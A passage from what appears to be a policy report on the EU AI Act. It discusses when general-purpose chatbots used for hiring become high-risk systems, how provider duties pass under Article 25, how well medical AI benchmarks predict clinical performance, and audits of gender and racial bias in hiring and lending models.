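| OpenAI, October 2025 | Yes, with a condition | Required for high-stakes decisions | Not part of this rule |
| Google, December 2024 | Yes, with a condition | Supervision required where rights are at stake | Not part of this rule |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Yes, with conditions | Required, by a qualified professional | Required |

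These versions would not satisfy paragraph 12 for hiring. All three companies permit the use on conditions, which an employer can meet by reviewing the chatbot's ranking before acting on it. Human review does not change a system's class, so a policy that permits the use subject to review still permits a high-risk use. Anthropic's policy protects applicants best, but it may be the worst of the three at satisfying paragraph 12, because it names CV screening and explains how to do it responsibly, which comes close to giving instructions for that use.

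The companies wrote these policies for customers around the world and revise them often. To satisfy paragraph 12, a company would need a rule such as "do not use this product to evaluate job applicants in the EU". It would also have to remove recruitment from its examples and train its sales staff accordingly. It could still offer a separate hiring product and carry out the assessment for that product.

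### Combined and agentic systems

A related dispute concerns products built from several AI systems. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats a combination as one system if its parts have a joint purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about a person. A part that would be exempt on its own, such as a tool that files CVs into folders, then loses its exemption. The Commission applies the same rule to agentic systems, whose components plan and act together, if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 76, procedural parts can remain exempt if they are genuinely separable and do not shape or feed the outputs that influence the decision.

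The rule stops a firm from avoiding high-risk classification by splitting its ranking tool into parts. But BSA objects that the rule could make a harmless component high-risk because of how someone else later uses it. A company that sells document-conversion software does not control whether a customer connects the software to a ranking tool, and BSA argues that the duties should fall on the customer.

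This objection has little force against paragraph 75, where the Commission classifies the combination and does not make the component's supplier responsible for it. The natural provider is whoever assembled the combination and put it on the market. The objection has more force against paragraph 90, where the Commission writes that a component that meets an exemption condition "will still be classified as high-risk" if it forms part of such a combination. That wording applies to the component itself. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraphs 77 and 78, under which a system's class depends on what its provider intends and the provider assesses this before sale. A converter that was exempt when sold should not later become its maker's high-risk system because a buyer made it part of such a combination.

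Another defect in paragraph 90 is that it removes the exemption from a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that the combined system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, the paragraph would remove the exemption from a component that only deletes duplicate applications if it worked alongside an agent, even if no part of the combined system evaluated anybody. The paragraph also refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it presumably means paragraph 75. Both look like drafting errors, which the Commission could correct by repeating the condition and changing the reference.

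DIHK points out that businesses increasingly combine agents from different vendors with open-source components and simple rule-based tools, and that "material influence" gives them no clear way to decide where one system ends. Better drafting would not entirely solve this problem. If the combination profiles people, each AI system within it may become high-risk. DIHK notes that many agents only pass on information, handle documents or coordinate work, and it wants the Commission not to presume that these are high-risk merely because several AI components interact. The Commission's paragraph 75 already supports this for agents with no high-risk purpose. DIHK also relies on the fact that a human makes the final decision, but that should not exempt an agent that narrows 400 applicants to 20 from high-risk status.

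General-purpose agents make the boundary even harder to find. An employer might tell an agent to "find me three good people for the warehouse job". Without further instruction, the agent may then search a mailbox, read the CVs, compare them and discard most of them. Nobody configured a ranking tool in advance, so there is no fixed architecture to assess. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. In this example, the classification would again depend on paragraph 12 and whether the agent's provider had excluded recruitment.

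### How Article 25 passes duties to the customer

Article 25 applies to anyone who makes the chatbot high-risk after its provider has sold it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties become providers of a high-risk system if they rebrand or substantially modify a system that is already high-risk, or if they change the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk in a way that makes it so. The Act expressly includes general-purpose systems in the rule on changes of purpose.

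A human resources software company that resells another firm's ranking tool under its own brand becomes the tool's provider, though the two companies can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants also becomes a provider, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The employer then has the same duties as a company that built a ranking tool to sell, including the conformity assessment. The original company is no longer the provider of that specific system.

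A software firm that sells its own ranking product, built on a language model, is that product's provider even without Article 25. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that obligations can apply to both the product and the model, but that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in limited circumstances. The Commission's 2025 guidance sets the indicative threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs would fall far below that.

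The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown in the provider's own documents. A customer can therefore change the purpose only by using the system for something outside it. If a vendor advertises its chatbot for recruitment, an employer who recruits with it has not changed its purpose. BSA considers Article 25 a complete answer to the problem of general-purpose systems, arguing that any customer who uses one for a high-risk purpose has changed its purpose and should alone be responsible as provider. That argument conflicts with the Act's definition, as does DLA Piper's similar starting position that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose.

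BSA does identify a real consequence of paragraph 12, however, which is that the vendor rather than the customer would be the provider in a large group of cases. The provision on changes of purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the Commission deems a broadly marketed chatbot high-risk from the start, that provision does not apply, and the vendor remains the provider unless the customer rebrands or substantially modifies the chatbot. Under the draft's wording, each case is more likely to have a single provider than the split responsibility BSA fears. But that provider would be a different company from the one BSA expects, and there would be some uncertainty about which company it is.

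Which of them should carry the duties is partly a policy question. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, allocates duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. For the chatbot, these principles favour different parties. The employer controls which applicants the system ranks and how recruiters use the result, while the vendor can easily foresee such uses and earns money from them. The vendor also has far more technical knowledge. This favours sharing the work, whoever is formally the provider, and makes the duty to pass on information important.

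### What the upstream company must supply

The Act has three provisions on information, which cover different relationships.

- Under Article 25(2), a company whose system has acquired a new provider must cooperate closely with that provider. It must supply the necessary information and the technical access and other help that the new provider can reasonably expect, especially for the conformity assessment.
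- Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies an AI system, tool, service or component for it must have a written agreement. The agreement specifies the information, access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.
- Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their systems. It has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those firms to meet their own obligations.

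Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the model documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. A software firm needs these facts to build a working product. The list does not include how often the model underrates a qualified applicant or whether it does so more often for women. The firm would have to measure that itself or negotiate for the vendor's help under Article 25(4). A large recruitment company may be able to negotiate, but a small employer on a standard subscription usually has to accept the vendor's terms. In either case, the vendor can protect its trade secrets.

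Article 25(2) also has an exception, important for chatbots, that lets a company withhold the documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion good enough for paragraph 12 would probably meet this test too. An employer who ignored the exclusion could then become the provider of a high-risk system without any right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to assess that system. This seems fair to the vendor. It gives employers a strong reason to read the exclusions before they start, and gives vendors another reason to write them clearly.

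### A worked example: an employer ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a shop manager's job and has an ordinary business subscription to a general chatbot. Its personnel manager writes standing instructions for the chatbot to score each CV from one to ten against the job description and list the best twenty. Recruiters read those twenty and decide whom to interview.

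The use is high-risk for the same reasons as the recruitment firm's ranking tool. Whether the retailer or the vendor is the provider depends on how the vendor has presented the chatbot.

| The vendor's position on hiring | High-risk before the retailer uses it? | Provider under the draft | Provider on BSA's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the chatbot for shortlisting | Yes | Vendor | Probably the vendor |
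| Sells it for any office task and allows hiring with human review | Yes, under paragraph 12 | Vendor | Retailer |
| Excludes hiring clearly in all materials | No | Retailer | Retailer |

The middle row is likely to be the most common case, the one where the two readings differ, and the riskiest for the retailer. If the retailer relies on the draft guidelines and regards itself as only a deployer, there may be no conformity assessment at all, because the vendor took BSA's view. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could later side with the vendor. Before entering any CVs, the retailer should ask the vendor in writing whether hiring is within the product's intended purpose and whether the vendor has assessed the product for that use. Unless the answer to both questions is a clear yes, the retailer would do better to buy a dedicated tool or leave the ranking to its recruiters.

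In the bottom row, the retailer has clearly given the chatbot a new purpose, since it wrote instructions for ranking and told staff to follow them. The case would be less clear if one recruiter, against company policy, pasted five CVs into the chatbot to rank them. Under BSA's position that "any use" for a high-risk purpose changes the intended purpose, that recruiter's act would make the retailer a provider. A more sensible reading would require that the organisation chose the practice or at least tolerated it, but the draft guidelines do not address this.

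### Where the guidelines stand

The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when a third party becomes a provider. By early December, neither these nor the final classification guidelines appeared to be out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, mentions neither. It reports that the Advisory Forum had discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its future advice.

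The high-risk rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline of the Act. Vendors therefore have about a year to decide which uses their general-purpose products are intended for. Employers who already rank applicants with a chatbot have the same time to find out whether they count as its provider under the Act.

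## Do a model's test scores predict how it performs with patients and clinicians?

Whoever counts as the provider of a high-risk system must show that it works for its intended purpose. The easiest evidence to obtain is the developer's published test scores, such as Fable 5.1's 66.7% on HealthBench. A hospital could choose a product by comparing these scores only if they predicted performance in use. Medicine is the best field in which to check whether they do, because researchers have tested language models on simulated consultations, on real patients' records and in working clinics. On this evidence, a high score is a good reason to try a model, but nobody could have used it to calculate the effect on patients.

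### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Some of the strongest evidence for the models comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Earlier tests usually gave a model a tidy summary and a choice of answers. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, head of the company's health unit, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In Microsoft's test, the diagnostician has to ask for each piece of information.

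In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only the findings requested. If the original patient never had a test that is ordered, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model scores the final diagnosis out of five, and a four counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

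Physicians checked both models. They flagged eight of 508 gatekeeper replies as possibly inappropriate, none of which revealed the diagnosis. They disagreed with the marking on five of 112 diagnoses, mostly because it was too strict.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected the antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across models from several companies, the arrangement raised accuracy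 by an average of 11 percentage points, so even in a simulation the score measures the whole system.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports 2026 results in which MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The emergency result is more useful to a hospital because it means the system's advantage extends beyond rare conditions.

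### What the simulation measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Microsoft's test measures how well a test-taker reasons towards a diagnosis when a reliable informant answers every question from a complete file. A hospital manager who reads "83%" probably concludes that the system would be right about 83% of the hospital's patients, but the test can't support that conclusion.

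Part of the difference is the mix of patients. Nori and colleagues point out that the journal's cases include nobody who was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. Suppose 1,000 people call an ambulance triage line and ten are seriously ill. A system that raises the alarm for nine of the ten does very well on a test made up only of ill people. If it also raises the alarm for one in ten of the other 990, it sends out 99 unnecessary ambulances, which the test would not measure. The emergency cases are probably closer to ordinary practice, but The Express Tribune describes their source as a database of emergency room admissions. If that means patients admitted to hospital, this set also leaves out people whom a doctor examined and sent home.

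The size of the system's lead over doctors also depends on what the rules allow a doctor to do. Access to reference works raised the physicians' score by 14 points on the same kind of case. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, and the 21 in the 2025 version were all generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison would be with a whole hospital team, but nobody has run that comparison on this test. The existing comparison is about right for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within reach.

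Tests on real patients' records deal with some of these problems. In *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026), Rock-Torcivia reports that OpenAI's older o1 model gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. According to M3 Global Research, the records came from 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. These were ordinary patients rather than teaching cases, but hospital staff had already questioned them and written down the answers, which is much of the work a triage line has to do.

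A model can also reach the correct final diagnosis after overlooking other conditions it should have considered. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School tested models on several stages of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. In triage, this list matters more than the final diagnosis. A nurse on the telephone does not need to know which illness a caller has, but if a heart attack is missing from the list, nobody will ask the questions that would reveal it.

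Microsoft's next study should fill several of these gaps. Patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft has not given a start date.

### How often does ChatGPT Health miss an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had tested the advice it gives on how urgently to seek care. They wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. They then varied each version in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's sex, which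 produced 960 responses. In half of the responses, doctors had agreed on a single right answer:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

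The last row attracted the most attention, but its 64 responses come from only two scenarios, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The product underrated the urgency of 28 of 32 versions of an asthma attack and five of 32 versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The product recommended the emergency department in all 128 of those responses.

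The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and the blood results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This serious error recurred often enough to count as a weakness. But a reviewer can learn much less from sixteen variations on one patient than from sixteen different patients, so 52% is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

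The format of the questions also affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested how much this mattered in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). In one experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each model 25 times with a choice of letters and 25 times with no set options. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero to 25, while two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

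A second experiment gives reason to doubt that free text is simply the fairer test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 original cases in four formats. The models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of responses to the original questions. When patients described the same facts in everyday language, the figure was 78.7% if the models replied freely and 84.4% if they had to answer with one letter. On the four cases behind the 52% figure, the models underrated the emergency in 17% of responses to the original questions, 50% of free-text replies and 21% of single-letter replies to everyday messages.

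The 50% arose from the scale used for marking. Every one of those answers told the patient to see somebody the same day, but the scale had no such option, so the markers recorded the advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as a failure. Same-day advice was wrong only if the patient could not safely have waited a few more hours, which the score does not show. A physician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were hard to mark, and rated 20 as clinically safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, not ChatGPT Health itself. Those models gave a new answer in each format, so the researchers cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the marking.

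The original study is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are. This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, and a developer can act on the asthma failure straight away without knowing its true rate. Good results call for the same caution, because a developer can't assume that a high score on lettered questions will carry over to conversation.

### Incomplete information, conversation and guessing

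Real users rarely know their blood results, and the ChatGPT Health test gives an idea of how the product performs without them. Among patients who should have stayed at home, the product was too cautious in 34.4% of responses when it had measurements and in 95.3% when it had only symptoms and history. A benchmark of complete records would have missed most of that difference. Too much caution is harmful because a triage line that sends nearly everyone with a mild complaint to a doctor saves no work and delays care for people who are ill.

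But more information didn't always help. ChatGPT Health underrated diabetic ketoacidosis in five of 16 responses when it had the laboratory values and in none when it had only the symptoms. It sometimes described normal potassium or kidney function as reassuring, although the full results met the criteria for an emergency. Similarly, when a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, it displayed its crisis message in all 16 responses without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. Blood results have no bearing on whether such a patient needs urgent help, so few testers would have thought to vary them.

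Nurses ask for missing information, and language models often try to do the same. In the four emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report. A test that ends after one message cannot show whether this works. The patient has to understand the question, answer it correctly and then follow the advice, and a failure at any of these steps can lead to a bad outcome even when the model's medical knowledge is good. The user may also influence the model's advice. In borderline cases, a remark designed to anchor ChatGPT Health's judgement raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%.

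The best way to measure the combined effect is to have people use the systems. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses the ChatGPT Health test and an Oxford-led randomised study in which Bean and colleagues tested language models as medical assistants for the public. He expects the models to improve, but he regards real-world triage as the deciding test and thinks clinicians currently do better at it.

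Guessing also creates a gap between test scores and performance in practice. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

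Two models with the same accuracy can give very different numbers of wrong answers. Suppose each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one gives 24 wrong answers and declines six times, while the other gives three wrong answers and declines 27 times. Their guessing rates, the share of those 30 questions they answered wrongly instead of declining, are 80% and 10%. If the questions were calls to a triage line that passes every declined call to a nurse, the first model would assign 24 wrong priorities and the second would assign three. Only 24 of the first model's 94 answers are wrong, so its guessing rate is not the share of its answers that are wrong. A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

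Whether a model guesses also depends on its instructions. The prompt in the ChatGPT Health test required a letter as the answer in every case, so the product could not decline to answer. A firm that builds a triage system can allow "pass this call to a nurse" as an answer, but it has to measure how often the system passes calls on and whether they are the right ones.

### What happened in working clinics in Nairobi

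Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model during real patient visits. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes in the background at several points in a visit. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician makes every decision. Penda built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which stronger models were already replacing by the time the results came out.

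*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice directly harmed a patient.

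No benchmark would have predicted these figures. GPT-4o alone solved 49.3% of Microsoft's simulated cases, more than twice the physicians' 19.9% in the same 2025 paper. Its effect in Nairobi depended largely on how Penda introduced it. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only when a clinician asked. Penda's staff reviewed 100 of its responses, rated 85 as good or outstanding and judged none unsafe. Yet clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

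Penda then changed nearly everything around the model. It moved some alerts earlier, because those that arrived when the patient left for the pharmacy came after the clinician had explained the treatment. It made the red alerts less sensitive to gaps in a patient's history, since they were interrupting too many visits. When heavy use slowed the tool down, Penda rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Even so, after the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer serious ones unresolved than colleagues who could not. The effect grew after Penda added coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Because advice is no use after the decision, the most capable model is not always the most suitable, and Penda valued speed over the extra ability of slower reasoning models.

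Employees of both Penda and OpenAI helped write the study, and OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the notes. The random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias but do not remove it. The physicians judged what clinicians had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. This is more of a concern for the 32% fall in history-taking errors than for the results on wrong diagnoses and prescriptions.

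Korom and colleagues did not detect a significant difference in patient outcomes. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Penda had this information for fewer than four in ten visits, and most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Even so, it supports only the claim that the tool reduced errors and does not show that patients were healthier as a result.

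It is also uncertain how far the findings apply elsewhere. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, provide most of Penda's care. Judging from the published figures, roughly a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error. A clinic with fewer errors has less to gain from the same alerts, and its staff might find them more of a nuisance. The study also gives developers a reason to be careful when using language models to mark medical tests. GPT-4.1's ratings of the Nairobi visits showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed a 13% fall.

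### What each kind of evidence can justify

A hospital or ambulance service can match each kind of evidence to a decision of suitable size.

| Evidence | Decision it can justify | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions with set answers | Put the model on a shortlist | Whether it asks for missing facts, and how it behaves in conversation |
| Simulated consultations | Pay for a supervised clinical study | False alarms among healthy people, and how real patients answer |
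| Past patients' records | Run the system on local cases without acting on its output | Whether anyone would use the advice, and what they would do with it |
| Hazard tests of the finished product | Fix a fault or postpone the launch | How common the fault is in ordinary use |
| Randomised study in a working service | Use the same system in similar services | Patients' health, unless the study measured it, and the effect of changing the model |

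The ambulance service could copy a method from Penda's study before it lets software set any priorities. For clinicians without access to AI Consult, the tool ran in what Penda calls shadow mode, checking every visit and recording its response but displaying nothing. The ambulance service could have a model assign a priority to each call in the same way while nurses continued to decide. After a few months, it could compare both sets of priorities with what the hospital found when each patient arrived, and follow up a sample of the callers who never went to hospital. It would then have figures for its own callers, including those who were healthy, confused or speaking a second language.

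In shadow mode, the model would receive only the answers to questions that a nurse had thought to ask, so the results would not show how well the model itself questions a frightened caller. If the service wanted the model to conduct the calls, it would need a further trial in which a nurse listened to each one and could step in.

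## Are general-purpose models accurate and fair enough for decisions about people?

A hospital usually finds out when a triage system makes a serious mistake. In hiring and lending, the main harm is unfair treatment, which is much harder to notice. In legal work, the main harm is false statements about the law or the facts. The EU's high-risk list includes uses in all these fields.

Published tests do not support a general claim that language models are fair or accurate enough for decisions about people. In simple hiring tests, most recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants, so these tests do not show that the models simply copy the prejudices of human recruiters. In a lending test, most of the models put minority neighbourhoods at a large disadvantage. The gaps also change with the wording of the prompt, so a result from one setup does not reliably predict the result in another.

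### How a bias audit works

Economists developed a way to study human recruiters by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group, usually the name, and counting the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a US experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. To audit a language model, researchers show it the same CV under different names and compare its answers. A consistent difference must come from the name, although a name also suggests education, income and citizenship.

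An employer can also compare selection rates among its real applicants, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get through. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, the employer divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a result below 0.80 as a warning. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

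The ratio is easy to misread when numbers are small. Suppose half of the retailer's 400 applicants are women, and the chatbot puts twelve men and eight women on its list of twenty. The selection rates are 6% for men and 4% for women, so the ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule. But choosing twenty applicants at random would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of three percentage points gives a ratio of 0.94 when the rates are 50% and 47%, but 0.40 when they are 5% and 2%.

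Even with thousands of applicants, the ratio can't show why the rates differ or whether the tool chose the right people. Choosing applicants by lottery would pass, because each group would be selected at about the same rate. The name test can miss disparities caused by other details in a CV. A tool that marks down career breaks will treat two CVs the same if they differ only in the name, but it may still reject more women than men. An employer therefore needs both measures and a check on accuracy.

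### What recent audits found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) gave fourteen models real US job advertisements and fictitious candidates, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate a salary for each CV. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) tested models on prompts more like those an employer would write. For lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real US mortgage applications and changed the neighbourhood from mainly White to minority, leaving the finances the same.

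| Audit | Models | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14, released 2023–2026 | Black or White name, 24,024 pairs per model | The one 2023 model favoured White names by 2.12 points; nine newer ones favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points; four showed no clear gap |
| Gao and colleagues, gender | 13 of the same models | Male or female name, 48,048 pairs per model | The 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points; ten newer ones favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points; two showed no clear gap |
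| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Name, pronouns and descriptive wording on 2,484 CVs | All five gave men higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82% |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | Race and gender, in simple and realistic prompts | Almost no gap in simple prompts; up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants in realistic ones |
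| *Hidden in the Reasons* | Four small open models | Racial make-up of the neighbourhood | Three of the four refused minority neighbourhoods more often, by up to 20.6 points |

Studies of models used to screen job applicants have found gender bias in both directions. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can match CVs to job descriptions. According to Keita and colleagues, these models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women, so anyone relying on the 2024 study would be wrong about the direction of their bias. Gao and colleagues point out that bias in either direction is unacceptable, because a screener that systematically favours any group fails to treat applicants equally.

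The average gap also understates how much a name can matter to an individual applicant, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Roughly 2,200 of these favoured the Black candidate and 1,500 the White one, leaving an average gap of three points. The best model on this measure, Google's Gemma 4 31B, changed its answer in about 2% of pairs.

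None of these audits tested the current market-leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The four mortgage models are much smaller, with seven or eight billion parameters, so a bank should not assume that a larger model would have the same 20-point gap or that it would have none.

### Why the findings conflict, and why an update can reverse them

Some of the audits' findings appear to conflict only because the audits measured different things. A model can select more women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them, so a vendor that tested only the shortlist would correctly report no disadvantage to women at that stage but miss the lower salaries.

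The male and female CVs in Keita and colleagues' study differed in more than the name, since the men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When both versions had the same wording, the result depended on a single line telling the model what role to play. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior HR expert.

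Karvonen and Marks show that adding realistic detail to a prompt can widen the gaps between groups. They first used simple prompts like those in earlier studies, with real CVs from information technology and an instruction not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. They then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description and a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap in Mistral's open model rose from 2 points to 11.

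Karvonen and Marks next asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, and the gap disappeared. It came back when they added that only the top 10% of candidates should get through. The gap was about the same after they deleted Meta's remarks about welcoming people of all backgrounds, which suggests that those remarks had not tilted the models. Nobody could have predicted these results from the simple test. The prompts still left out detailed job descriptions, so a real employer's setup would differ again.

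A language model bases each answer on all the text it is given rather than on a fixed scoring formula, so a sentence about company culture can change a borderline hiring decision even though it has nothing to do with the candidate. An auditor's choices about how to design the audit can also change the model's decisions. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the effects of these choices are comparable to demographic bias.

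Replacing the model can affect bias as much as rewriting the prompt. In Gao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap on race or gender. The researchers suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then removed it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of the fourteen models they audited dates from before 2024. Whatever the cause, a vendor that swaps the model behind its product may reverse the gap even if the customer's instructions stay the same.

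### Can instructions or explanations solve the problem?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and found that none worked reliably once the prompt became realistic. In the mortgage audit, instructions against bias did not consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

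Recruiters may not be able to detect bias by reading a model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the race or gender changed, and neither appeared in its written reasoning. In the mortgage audit, the reasons given matched real lenders' reasons poorly. Instructions against bias also widened the gap in refusals marked "Other". That reason gives an applicant little to act on, whereas someone refused for too much debt can check the figure or pay some off.

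Removing applicants' names doesn't fully prevent bias either. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black universities such as Howard and Morehouse.

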